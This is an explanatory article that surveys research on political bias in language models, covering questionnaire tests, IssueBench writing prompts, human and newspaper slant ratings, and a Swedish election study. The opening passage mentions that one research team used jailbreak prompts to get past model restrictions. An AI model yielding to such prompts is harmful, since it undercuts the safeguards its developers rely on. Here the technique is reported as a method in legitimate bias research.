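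Peng and colleagues describe their approach as close to ordinary use because they didn't assign the models a political identity. But they acknowledge in the revised preprint that survey questions may miss how models behave in conversation. They also say in the 2024 version that they used jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's restrictions, to get answers to sensitive questions. Those answers have the same weakness as the forced answers to the Political Compass.

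### World Values Survey statements in 30 versions

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, examined how much the choice of questionnaire matters. They combined the Political Compass propositions with political statements from the long-running World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They labelled each of the resulting 89 statements as left or right and as economic or cultural.

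GPT-4 then rewrote every statement twice, once to keep its meaning and once to express the opposite political side. The researchers combined each of the three versions with ten openings, including "Please respond to the provided statement", a request for a number from 1 to 5, and no opening at all, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, producing 88,110 responses.

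A stance classifier labelled the free-text responses as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. An off-the-shelf classifier performed badly, so the researchers trained it further on 1,320 responses that one of them had labelled by hand. They kept only the labels in which the classifier had at least 90% confidence, which improved accuracy but removed about a third of the data. If the classifier was least confident about hedged or ambiguous answers, the remaining responses would make models look more decided than they were.

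For the statements on each side, the measure subtracts the share of responses that disagree from the share that agree:

bias = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

A, D and N are the numbers of responses that agree, disagree and are neutral. The total score is then:

(bias on right-wing statements − bias on left-wing statements) / 2

It runs from −1 for a consistently left-wing model to 1 for a consistently right-wing one. Suppose a model gives these invented responses:

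| Statements | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left-wing | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Right-wing | 25 | 55 | 20 | −0.30 |

The model in the table has a total score of (−0.30 − 0.40)/2, or −0.35. A model that agreed with every statement would score 0, so acquiescence alone doesn't create a lean. Neutral answers pull the score towards zero, so a forced choice can exaggerate a lean. If the model in the table had to pick a side every time, and its neutral answers split in the same proportions as its other answers, its score would be −0.44.

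No model was clearly right-wing. The base models scored close to zero overall, while the tuned versions were further left, as Aldahoul and colleagues also found with different questions. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 well to the left. However, the base models were very sensitive to how the prompt opened. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "Please respond".

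The Political Compass propositions made GPT-3.5 look further left overall than the World Values Survey statements did. They also exaggerated the cultural lean of two Mistral models and one Llama model. Both tests used the same openings and classifier, so the difference must come largely from the statements.

Faulborn and colleagues blame irrelevant propositions and loaded ones, whose wording pushes people towards an answer. They show that GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, but also with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. These answers show how much wording matters, but they don't explain the exaggeration, because the Political Compass produced the more right-wing one. The extreme wording of some other propositions is a more likely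 cause. For example, a moderate conservative who rejects the proposition that "our race" has many superior qualities compared with others gives the same answer as someone on the left.

The word "exaggerates" also implies that the World Values Survey is more accurate. It is the better-documented questionnaire, but its designers tested it on people, and GPT-4 rewrote the statements for two-thirds of the prompts. One original statement favours a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. The rewritten opposite favours a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Many conservatives would agree with the second statement, yet the measure counts agreement as left-wing.

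The two questionnaires still ranked the models in a broadly similar order. They agreed on the order of roughly 80% of pairs of models on cultural issues (rank correlation 0.6) and 85% on economic ones (0.71). The Political Compass can therefore rank models roughly, but the size of a model's lean depends heavily on the questionnaire.

### One abortion question in four formats

The Pew question on abortion can show how these choices affect a single issue. Score "legal in all cases" as 1, "legal in most cases" as 0.67, "illegal in most cases" as 0.33 and "illegal in all cases" as 0. A tester who puts the question to an invented model many times might get these results:

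| Format | Typical result | Apparent stance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Legal in all cases" listed first | Average of 0.60 | Leans towards legal |
| "Illegal in all cases" listed first | Average of 0.40 | Leans towards illegal |
| Extra option, "No opinion" | Picks "No opinion" 80% of the time | None |
| Free text | Gives both sides, then supports legal abortion up to 15 weeks | Legal, with a limit |

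The difference between the first two rows is realistic for a small model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answers moved a small model's average by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect can be much larger. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 almost always picked the last option, calling itself "strongly conservative" in 99.6% of runs and "strongly liberal" in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the list.

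Testers can average out this effect. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) put the answers in many different orders, which separates a preference for an answer from a preference for a letter such as "A". For the invented model, averaging the two orders gives 0.50, midway between the two sides.

Even if testers average results, they still have to decide whether to offer "No opinion" as an answer. *Think Again!* (2025) includes that option in its example of how a model can decline to answer. If the option is missing, a model that would have declined has to pick a side, and the tester cannot tell a weak preference from none. But offering it lets a model avoid a question on which its ordinary writing has a clear slant.

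The multiple-choice format may also affect a model's guess about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel had six models describe the person most likely to be asking a set of survey questions. In 94% of the descriptions, that person was a researcher, pollster or similar, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. The models' answers also changed greatly with the asker's stated politics, so there is good reason to doubt that ordinary users would get the same answers.

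Free-text answers avoid that clue and leave room for positions that Pew's four answers don't, such as a 15-week limit. But Pew's respondents chose from a list, so their answers are directly comparable only with a model's choices from the same list. A tester who wants to compare a model with the public and also learn what its users will read needs both formats.

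## IssueBench: political issues taken from real users' requests

Researchers who test free-text answers with made-up requests may miss what people actually ask, so Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Five of the seven researchers had also worked on the Political Compass study. IssueBench's 2.49 million prompts all ask for help writing something, such as an essay, a speech or a song. The team chose writing because it is among the most popular uses of chatbots, and because what a model writes for one user can also influence that user's audience.

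The study appeared in a journal in April 2026, but the researchers tested eight of its models in November 2024: GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5 and two of OLMo 2. They added Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025.

### From 1.77 million messages to 212 issues

The team took the first message of every conversation in five datasets and narrowed these messages down in several steps:

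| Step | What remained |
| --- | --- |
| Collect first messages | 1.77 million messages |
| Remove other languages, programming requests and other obvious mismatches | 408,100 messages |
| Keep those that GPT-4 judged political | 32,100 messages |
| Group similar messages | 19,600 messages in 396 clusters |
| Review the clusters by hand | 212 issues |

"Political" here covers any matter of public concern that people have debated or had to decide on together. To check GPT-4's labels, two people labelled 1,000 messages, and their final labels matched GPT-4's 94.7% of the time.

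A program grouped the messages by converting each one into an embedding, as Bang and colleagues did with headlines, and looking for clusters of at least 15 similar messages. Almost two-fifths of the political messages fitted no cluster and were left out, so IssueBench misses questions that few people asked. The researchers then discarded just over 180 clusters, about half of them spam, and named one issue for each of the rest. They kept the names fairly specific, for example "the legalization of marijuana" rather than "marijuana".

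This gives the researchers much less control over which issues are included than Bang and colleagues had with their list. However, the people in the logs are not representative of chatbot users. One dataset came from a website that gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and recorded what they typed. Another, a research collection called PRISM, supplied less than 0.5% of the first messages but more than 9% of the political ones.

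Each issue also counts once, whether its cluster had 15 messages or 540. "Political corruption" and "government corruption" are separate issues, as are "environmental sustainability" and "environmental protection". Another 25 issues are about crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which hardly anyone wants a balanced essay. A model that takes a side on half of the issues therefore does not necessarily take a side in half of the political texts it writes for users.

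### Combining the issues with writing requests

GPT-4 also picked out 8,700 political messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the issue with a blank. They removed any words that favoured a side but kept the spelling mistakes. For example, one user's request for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. Removing duplicates left 3,916 templates.

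Every issue comes in three versions. The neutral version only names the issue, such as "capitalism". The other two add a phrase such as "being good" or "being bad" to make the prompt directional. Combining the 212 issues, three versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The team used 1,000 of the templates for its main tests and collected almost 26 million responses. This was far more than it needed, since 250 templates with one response each gave nearly the same results for about a twentieth of the cost.

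With so many templates, the result for an issue no longer depends on how one request is worded. But each issue has only one neutral name, which appears in all of its neutral prompts. If that name favours a side, adding templates will not remove the bias.

The combinations are also less realistic than their parts. One template asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap", and IssueBench pairs it with every issue, including "the ethics of abortion". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, three people ranked sets of three prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Of the first places they awarded, including ties, 39% went to real prompts, 36% to prompts written by Claude Opus 4.8 and 25% to prompts made from templates. The gap was smaller for writing requests, and the three often disagreed.

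Because the issues and templates are separate, other researchers can put in their own issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) did so for the Swedish election of that year. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, combined 100 of the templates with 60 issues from US and Chinese news and ran the resulting prompts in English and Chinese. On issues about China, the share of Llama 3.3's responses that were entirely favourable rose from 7% in English to 17% in Chinese. The original IssueBench results cover only English, so they may not hold in other languages.

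### Turning the responses into labels

IssueBench labels each response on the five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or as a refusal. "Mostly pro" means about 90% of the text favours the issue, with a small mention of the other side. "Neutral/ambivalent" covers both plain description and a roughly even mix of arguments. An essay that is three-quarters favourable fits neither label well, so *Templated or fully synthetic?* lowered the threshold for "mostly" to 75% when it reused the scale.

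Two members of the team independently labelled 500 responses and disagreed on only 14. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Some of the labellers had helped to write the guidelines, which probably made agreement easier. When trained annotators applied the same scale to responses from Lim and Röttger's study, alpha was 0.77 in English and 0.76 in Chinese. This is still good agreement, but it suggests that the labels are less clear-cut than the original figure implies.

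To label millions of responses, Röttger and colleagues tried 13 models as stance classifiers and chose Llama 3.1 70B. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of the responses that deserve the label that the classifier finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

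The researchers marked 93 of the 500 responses as neutral. Llama labelled 65 responses neutral and was right about 54 of them, so its precision for this label was 54/65, or 0.83. Its recall was 54/93, or 0.58, because it labelled the other 39 neutral responses as leaning one way or the other. The F1 for the label was therefore 0.68. The macro F1, which is the unweighted average of the six labels' F1 scores, was 0.77. Merging "only" with "mostly" on each side raised the macro F1 to 0.88, so many of the mistakes were about how strongly a response favoured a side.

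Llama very rarely mistook one side for the other. Of the 347 responses that people labelled as favouring a side, it put three on the opposite side. The lead author later labelled another 900 responses from all ten tested models, and Llama put five of 712 on the wrong side. Its recall for neutral responses was also better this time, at 0.77. It labelled 156 responses neutral when the correct number was 157, because it missed about as many neutral responses as it wrongly labelled neutral.

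IssueBench therefore distinguishes support from opposition much better than it distinguishes a balanced essay from a hedged one. The cancelling makes the totals more trustworthy, but it may not happen on every issue. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the ten models tested, so it labelled its own writing. The 900 extra labels make a serious distortion unlikely, though only 90 of them were for that model.

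### The models' default stances

IssueBench counts a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral version get the same label. All ten models had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the 212 issues, ranging from 156 issues for the smaller Llama to 180 for GPT-4o-mini.

These numbers overstate how often the models took sides, because the shared label can be "neutral". It was neutral for 69 of GPT-4o-mini's 180 issues. On the other 111 (52% of all issues), most responses favoured or opposed the issue. The equivalent count for the other nine models was between 91 and 106. Some of these issues are crimes, such as domestic violence. Even if the 111 include all 25 of the crimes and hateful ideologies, GPT-4o-mini still had a one-sided default on 86 of the remaining 187 issues (46%).

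The rule can also miss a lean. If 45% of a model's responses were "only pro" and another 45% were "mostly pro", the model would be classed as having no clear tendency, although 90% of its responses favoured the same side.

The researchers looked at GPT-4o-mini issue by issue, since the ten models behaved very similarly. The five issues on which it was most consistently neutral included "the ethics of abortion", "US Democrats and Republicans" and "the societal impact of AI". The five on which its responses were most often entirely favourable were "the reduction of carbon emissions", gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability and the use of gender-inclusive language.

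Röttger and colleagues point out that Americans are divided on carbon emissions as well as on abortion, so they had some reason to expect balanced writing on both. But "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal rather than a question like "the ethics of abortion", so a user who asks for a speech about it may well want one in favour.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* suggests how much such wording can matter. It tested GPT 5.4 mini, a model from March 2026, on two sets of 50 writing requests about climate change, both intended to be neutral. One set put the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" into IssueBench's templates. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set, using real requests as examples. On a scale from −2 to 2, where negative scores mean the responses stress the urgency of climate action, responses averaged −1.56 for the templates and −0.06 for Claude's requests.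 On immigration, where negative scores mean the responses favour more immigration, the averages were −0.46 and 0.00.

The paper attributes most of the gap on climate change to the inserted phrase, which presupposes that the problem needs a response. That phrase does not come from IssueBench, so we can't assume the gap would be as large for "the reduction of carbon emissions". Claude's prompts are not necessarily a better guide to the default either, because Claude was told to make the neutral requests sound even-handed, which may invite balanced answers. Still, with a gap this large, a favourable default under one name for a climate issue is weak evidence of how the model writes under another.

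### What happens when the user asks for a side

The other two versions of each issue test whether a model writes what the user asks for. Röttger and colleagues call it "distorted stance bias" when a model consistently fails to. For example, a model would show this bias if it kept writing neutral or negative texts when asked to write about AI regulation being good.

The table shows the number of issues on which at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses had each label:

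| Majority label | Neutral version | "Being good" | "Being bad" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only pro | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Mostly pro | 55 | 77 | 0 |
| Neutral | 69 | 6 | 0 |
| Mostly con | 20 | 1 | 86 |
| Only con | 24 | 0 | 111 |
| Refusal | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No majority | 32 | 33 | 15 |

GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote in favour of 167 issues (79%) when asked to, and against 197 (93%). The crimes and hateful ideologies among the issues probably explain part of the difference, since the positive version of "domestic violence" is a request for a text about it being good. The smaller Llama model consistently refused 24 of the positive versions but only four of the negative ones, and few people would call such refusals a political bias.

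The smallest Qwen and OLMo models followed the instructions least often, on about 58% of issues. This figure probably understates their compliance, because "only pro" and "mostly pro" are counted as separate labels. If a model's responses on an issue were split evenly between the two, with a few neutral ones, the issue would not count as one where the model followed the instructions, even though nearly every response took the requested side.

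Hedging was much more common than outright failure. GPT-4o-mini consistently hedged on 77 of the positive versions (36%) and 86 of the negative ones (41%). DeepSeek-V3 hedged far more often when asked for praise than for criticism, on 98 positive versions but only 28 negative ones. The researchers treat hedging as a subtle form of distortion because it gives users a perspective they did not ask for. Users would presumably mind this more in a campaign slogan than in a school essay, which a sentence about the other side can strengthen.

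The researchers also examined whether a strong default makes a model harder to steer. Across issues and models, the share of "only pro" responses to the neutral version of an issue had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of "only pro" responses to positive prompts, and of −0.58 with the share of "only con" responses to negative prompts. So the more often the models wrote only praise by default, the less often they wrote only criticism on request. If carbon emissions follow this pattern, a user who asks for an article against cutting them will tend to get a more hedged text than a user who asks for one in favour.

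Röttger and colleagues conclude that stronger defaults are harder to overcome, but the defaults may not cause the difficulty. There are few good arguments for "helping the homeless being bad", and that shortage would make models both favour helping the homeless by default and hedge when asked to argue against it. The 25 crimes and hateful ideologies probably strengthen the correlation too, because models rarely praise them by default and readily condemn them on request. A correlation for contested issues alone would be better evidence about political steering.

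### The comparison with US voters

A default stance does not show which party a model is closer to, so the researchers needed data on voters. They used iSideWith, a voting advice application with millions of mostly American users, and found 20 questions that matched IssueBench issues. For each one, they recorded the answers of people who identified as Democratic or Republican voters. They then put voters and models on the same scale:

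net support = share in favour − share against

A model's response to the neutral version counts as "in favour" if it is labelled "only pro" or "mostly pro", and as "against" if it has either of the two "con" labels. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

On the legalisation of same-sex marriage, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and Republican voters scored −0.24. The paper gives two scores for Democrats. Its explanation of the calculation gives 0.88 (94% in favour and 6% against), but its reported results give 0.96, which would require 98% support. The appendix contains only averages over all 20 issues, so it can't be used to check which is right. An earlier preprint by Röttger and colleagues has the same discrepancy. With either score, the models are at most 0.07 from the Democrats and at least 1.15 from the Republicans.

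Democrats score lower than either figure in a proper opinion poll. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans favoured legal same-sex marriage in May 2026. If everyone else opposed it, the scores would be 0.74 and −0.26. The Republican score is almost the same as on iSideWith, but the models would be about 0.2 more favourable than Democrats instead of matching them.

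Voters' views also change. Gallup found that 55% of Republicans favoured same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022. Support has since fallen to 37%, which lowers their net support by 0.36, so a model that kept writing the same texts would now appear 0.36 further from them. A tester who repeats the comparison in later years has to check whether the model or the voters changed.

Across all 20 issues, the largest models from each of six families were an average distance of 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. If everyone takes a side, a distance of 0.77 means the shares in favour differ by about 38 percentage points. All six models were closer to Democrats than to US voters as a whole, from whom they were 0.33 to 0.42 away. On 17 issues, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On eight, including the death penalty, they took a more extreme position than the voters of either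 party.

Neutral responses make these distances harder to interpret. Voters answered yes or no, but a model could write a balanced essay, which counts for neither side. A model that wrote only balanced essays would score 0 on every issue, so it would always appear closer to the party whose voters were more evenly divided. On same-sex marriage, it would be 0.24 from Republicans and at least 0.88 from Democrats. This problem doesn't affect the result for same-sex marriage, where the models were far from zero, but it could affect issues on which they mostly wrote balanced texts.

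The voter data have weaknesses too. iSideWith describes its survey as "open and opt-in", so its users may differ from other voters in their party. Its question on same-sex marriage also offers answers besides yes and no, such as allowing civil unions without calling them marriage, or taking the government out of marriage altogether. The second is hard to count as either support or opposition.

The researchers also caution that their 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole. They used the issues that appeared both in the chatbot logs and on iSideWith, and these divide the parties. A different set could give different distances, especially if it included more subjects like policing, on which Aldahoul and colleagues found an otherwise liberal model to be strongly conservative.

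The comparison also cannot explain why the models were closer to Democrats. Röttger and colleagues mention that OpenAI, in its published guidelines, tells its models to "encourage fairness and kindness". Training on a general principle like this could lead a model to write in favour of same-sex marriage without any training on party positions.

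## How readers and reporters judged chatbots' answers

Röttger and colleagues had a language model decide which side each text favoured. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead showed about 10,000 Americans what models had written about disputed issues and asked whether it favoured a side. In June 2026, the Washington Post tested newer models on the same questions, but limited the answers to 30 words and had a reporter label them.

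### Ratings from 10,007 Americans

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions, as Harrison explains in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The topics included the death penalty, school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. The researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of the suggestions to the study.

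One question was whether the United States should abolish or retain the death penalty. Hall describes this as an issue on which people may agree about the basic facts but disagree about which values matter most. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers thought it leaned left. They rated an answer from Google's Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as leaning right, according to Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture*.

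Readers compared the answers head to head without knowing which models had written them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments, or about 18 per person. A model's score is the average of the judgments on its answers. Opposite judgments cancel out, so the results for each party's supporters are more informative than the overall score.

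On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and xAI's came second. The average scores for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. But Harrison reports that Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven. These results are hard to reconcile unless independents saw a slant in the opposite direction, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than the division between "slanted" and "neutral".

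The order also changed within months. When the researchers tested the major models available in late summer 2025, readers rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left. This is surprising because the New York Times had found that many of Grok's answers had shifted to the right by July 2025. But the newspaper used different questions, and Grok's answers depend heavily on its system prompt, so both results may be correct.

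### Whether the slant is in the text or the reader

A reader's party affects the ratings. In the late-summer test, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, and Democrats saw it in only three of the five models. A sample with more Republicans would therefore make the same answers look further left.

The direction of the slant is harder to explain by the readers' politics. Psychologists have often found a "hostile media effect", in which people with strong views on an issue think even-handed coverage is biased against them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* discusses this effect as an obstacle to writing answers that both sides trust. If the effect had driven the ratings, Democrats should have thought the models favoured Republicans. They mostly thought the opposite, so something in the answers probably gave them that impression.

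Loaded words may not be the main reason readers find a text biased. In an experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model made small wording changes to left-leaning news articles to make them less biased. The changes did not significantly affect how biased conservative readers found the articles, although AI-simulated readers did respond to them. The researchers suggest that people react more to how an article frames its argument. However, their edits were subtle, and they cite earlier work in which removing loaded language did make texts seem fairer to the other side.

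Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of Americans. This gap between simulated and real readers matters for any test that uses models as judges. Hall objects to developers testing for bias with their own models as judges.

Accurate answers can also seem slanted to readers. Someone who doubts climate science might rate a correct statement about global warming as left-leaning. Westwood and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that facts alone cannot settle. Harrison reports that the researchers plan to test more clearly factual questions next. Hall thinks readers might perceive even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as biased.

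### Why readers preferred balanced answers

The researchers also instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The resulting answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". Readers found these answers better and less slanted, and were more willing to trust them and to consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who had seen more slant to begin with.

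This is good evidence that readers preferred the neutral answers to the models' usual ones, but it doesn't show that Republicans would also prefer neutral answers to ones that leaned right. Hall therefore compares the quality ratings of answers that readers saw as favouring Democrats, Republicans or neither. Each party's supporters liked answers slanted their way more than other people did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the unslanted answers much higher.

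One likely reason is that readers often don't share their party's position. A Republican who opposes the death penalty, for example, has no reason to prefer an answer that defends it. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four issues each, drawn from a list of 20. Many did not consistently choose the liberal or conservative side.

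Readers may also be more likely to call an answer unslanted if they like it, whatever it contains. The Berkeley researchers found that ratings of approval, fairness, bias and trust all correlated strongly, so this effect could explain some of the apparent preference for unslanted answers.

Their own experiment avoids both problems. They had GPT-5.4 write one answer for each side of an issue and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side. They then showed people randomly chosen answers and grouped the ratings by each person's position on the issue, not by party. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5.4's default answers for comparison:

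| GPT-5.4's answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People approved of answers that took their side only 0.06 more than balanced ones, and they marked down answers from the other side by much more. When they rated "This AI response is fair" instead of "I approve of this AI response", balanced answers scored at most 2% lower than answers on the reader's own side. Hall's readers rated quality, which may be closer to fairness than to agreement. Most people rate balanced answers only slightly below those that share their opinion, though it would be too strong to conclude that they prefer balance.

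In written comments, readers praised the balanced answers for their respectful tone and for staying impartial even when they disagreed with the user. The researchers add that a lack of slant isn't enough, because a refusal may favour neither side and still leave everyone dissatisfied.

Across all issues, approval was on average less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued the reader's side, whichever side that was. On abortion, it was 26% lower among people who want abortion to be illegal in all or most cases. The researchers attribute such large drops to readers disapproving of including the opposing view at all. One reader wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" when objecting to a balanced answer on school vouchers for the same reason.

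### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post gave its questions to six models in June 2026. A reporter read each 30-word answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Post also checked that the models' answers were consistent.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the versions that the Post tested. The results were:

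| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The table shows results as of mid-2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per model, so each question is worth just over three points. GPT-5.5 gave 24 answers with only left-leaning arguments and one with only right-leaning arguments, a gap far too large to depend on a few questions. For example, it supported higher taxes on the wealthy and opposed the death penalty, which most Americans have favoured for decades.

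Grok's lean is much less certain, since it had 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. Gemini had two left-only answers and no right-only ones, so the difference is two for both models. Gemini gave both sides on 28 questions and Grok on only eight, though Mediaite calls the two "by far the most balanced". Grok's left-only and right-only answers offset one another across issues, and on trans rights, for example, it gave only right-leaning arguments. The Berkeley researchers saw a similar split in an earlier version, Grok 4.1, whose answers were more popular with the liberal side on abortion and with the conservative side on transgender athletes.

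Perhaps the oddest result came from Arya, a model that Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, so a company's description of its chatbot can be a poor guide to what the chatbot writes.

Google told the Post that Gemini gives balanced responses that don't favour any ideology, which fits the results. Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests each model for bias before launch. That claim is harder to reconcile with Claude's 13 left-only answers and no right-only ones, unless the test pushed Claude towards one side. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Gab and SpaceX, which now offers Grok, did not respond. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* had earlier reported that its models stay "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted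 prompts.

### The effect of the word limit

The strongest evidence that the test's design affected the results comes from *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, in which a critic of the Post reran it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The Post had sent the models a system prompt along with each question. Besides setting the 30-word limit, it told them to write at a ninth-grade level, to avoid the first person and not to "give the essay a title". The critic removed these instructions in stages and then dropped questions with a fringe position on one side. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

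| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit had a clear effect, but for GPT-5.5 the rest of the prompt mattered more. When the critic removed one sentence at a time, the sentence about the title seemed to have a larger effect than the one about grade level. The critic suspects that the word "essay" leads models to argue for one side, but this is only a guess, since these differences were within the margin of error.

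The last row of the table reflects a change in the questions, not in the models' behaviour. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The percentages fit 150 answers per model before this filter and 95 after it, which implies that it removed 11 of the 30 questions. Those 11 questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers and all 14 of Claude's.

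There are good reasons to leave out some of the questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Most Republicans would presumably say no, but an answer with arguments only against conquest counted as left-leaning. The Decoder reports that only Gemini's answer included an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. Gemini therefore avoided the left-leaning label with an answer that many conservatives would find strange.

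Another question was whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". The wording itself makes the left-leaning answer sound better.

The Post's results are still informative, because 30 words are enough to mention both sides. Gemini did so almost every time. This invented answer does so in 26 words: "The United States should abolish the death penalty because courts sometimes convict innocent people, although supporters argue that it deters murder and gives victims' families justice." A short answer has to leave something out, and GPT-5.5 nearly always left out the right-leaning arguments. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users get one-sided answers, since few of them set such a limit.

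The Post's labels also treat hedging as balance. The invented answer would count as "both", although it clearly supports abolition.

The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the answers for any preference between the sides. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 kept much of its lean even in the conditions where it usually mentioned both sides. The judges came from the same two companies as the models they scored, the arrangement Hall objects to. The critic checked 30 of the simpler labels (left, right or both) by hand and agreed with every one. That check supports those labels but doesn't show that the public would perceive the same preferences.

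Models that give balanced short answers may behave differently when a user keeps pushing. The company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages, with one model playing the user and four others judging the results. Grok 4.3 came first with 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 34%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30%. Because models played the user and judged the results, these scores need checking against human ratings. But Gemini came first in the Post's ranking and last in Vetto's, so the Post's ranking may not hold for long conversations.

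## Chatbots and party positions in the 2026 Swedish election

The Washington Post's reporter labelled answers as left or right, which suits a country with two large parties better than it suits Sweden, where eight parties sat in parliament before the election of 13 September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bastiaan Bruinsma of Chalmers University of Technology and four colleagues compared texts by six language models with the positions of all eight parties. They adapted the IssueBench method and wrote the prompts in Swedish.

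The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest. The team collected the responses between 30 July and 12 August through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models. Voters using the companies' own apps may get different responses, partly because the apps add system prompts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) points out that a user's earlier messages can also affect the answer, and that the team did not test this.

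### Issues from voting advice applications

Voting advice applications are convenient for such a test because they supply both the propositions and the parties' positions on them. Bruinsma and colleagues took all 97 propositions from three popular Swedish applications, run by the news site Altinget, the news agency TT and the newspaper Aftonbladet. The propositions include 16 on the economy, 15 on climate, environment and energy, 13 on migration and 11 on crime. None of those on rights, health or welfare is about abortion.

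They added ten statements of their own but left these out of the comparison with the parties. One entry in the full list, "How does AI affect society?", is a question that nobody can support or oppose.

The applications' designers had coded each party's position on each proposition as −2 ("completely disagree"), −1 ("disagree"), +1 ("agree") or +2 ("completely agree"), with no neutral code. They often combine experts' opinions, the parties' own answers and election manifestos, so a code can be partly a matter of judgment. The difference between "agree" and "completely agree" matters a lot.

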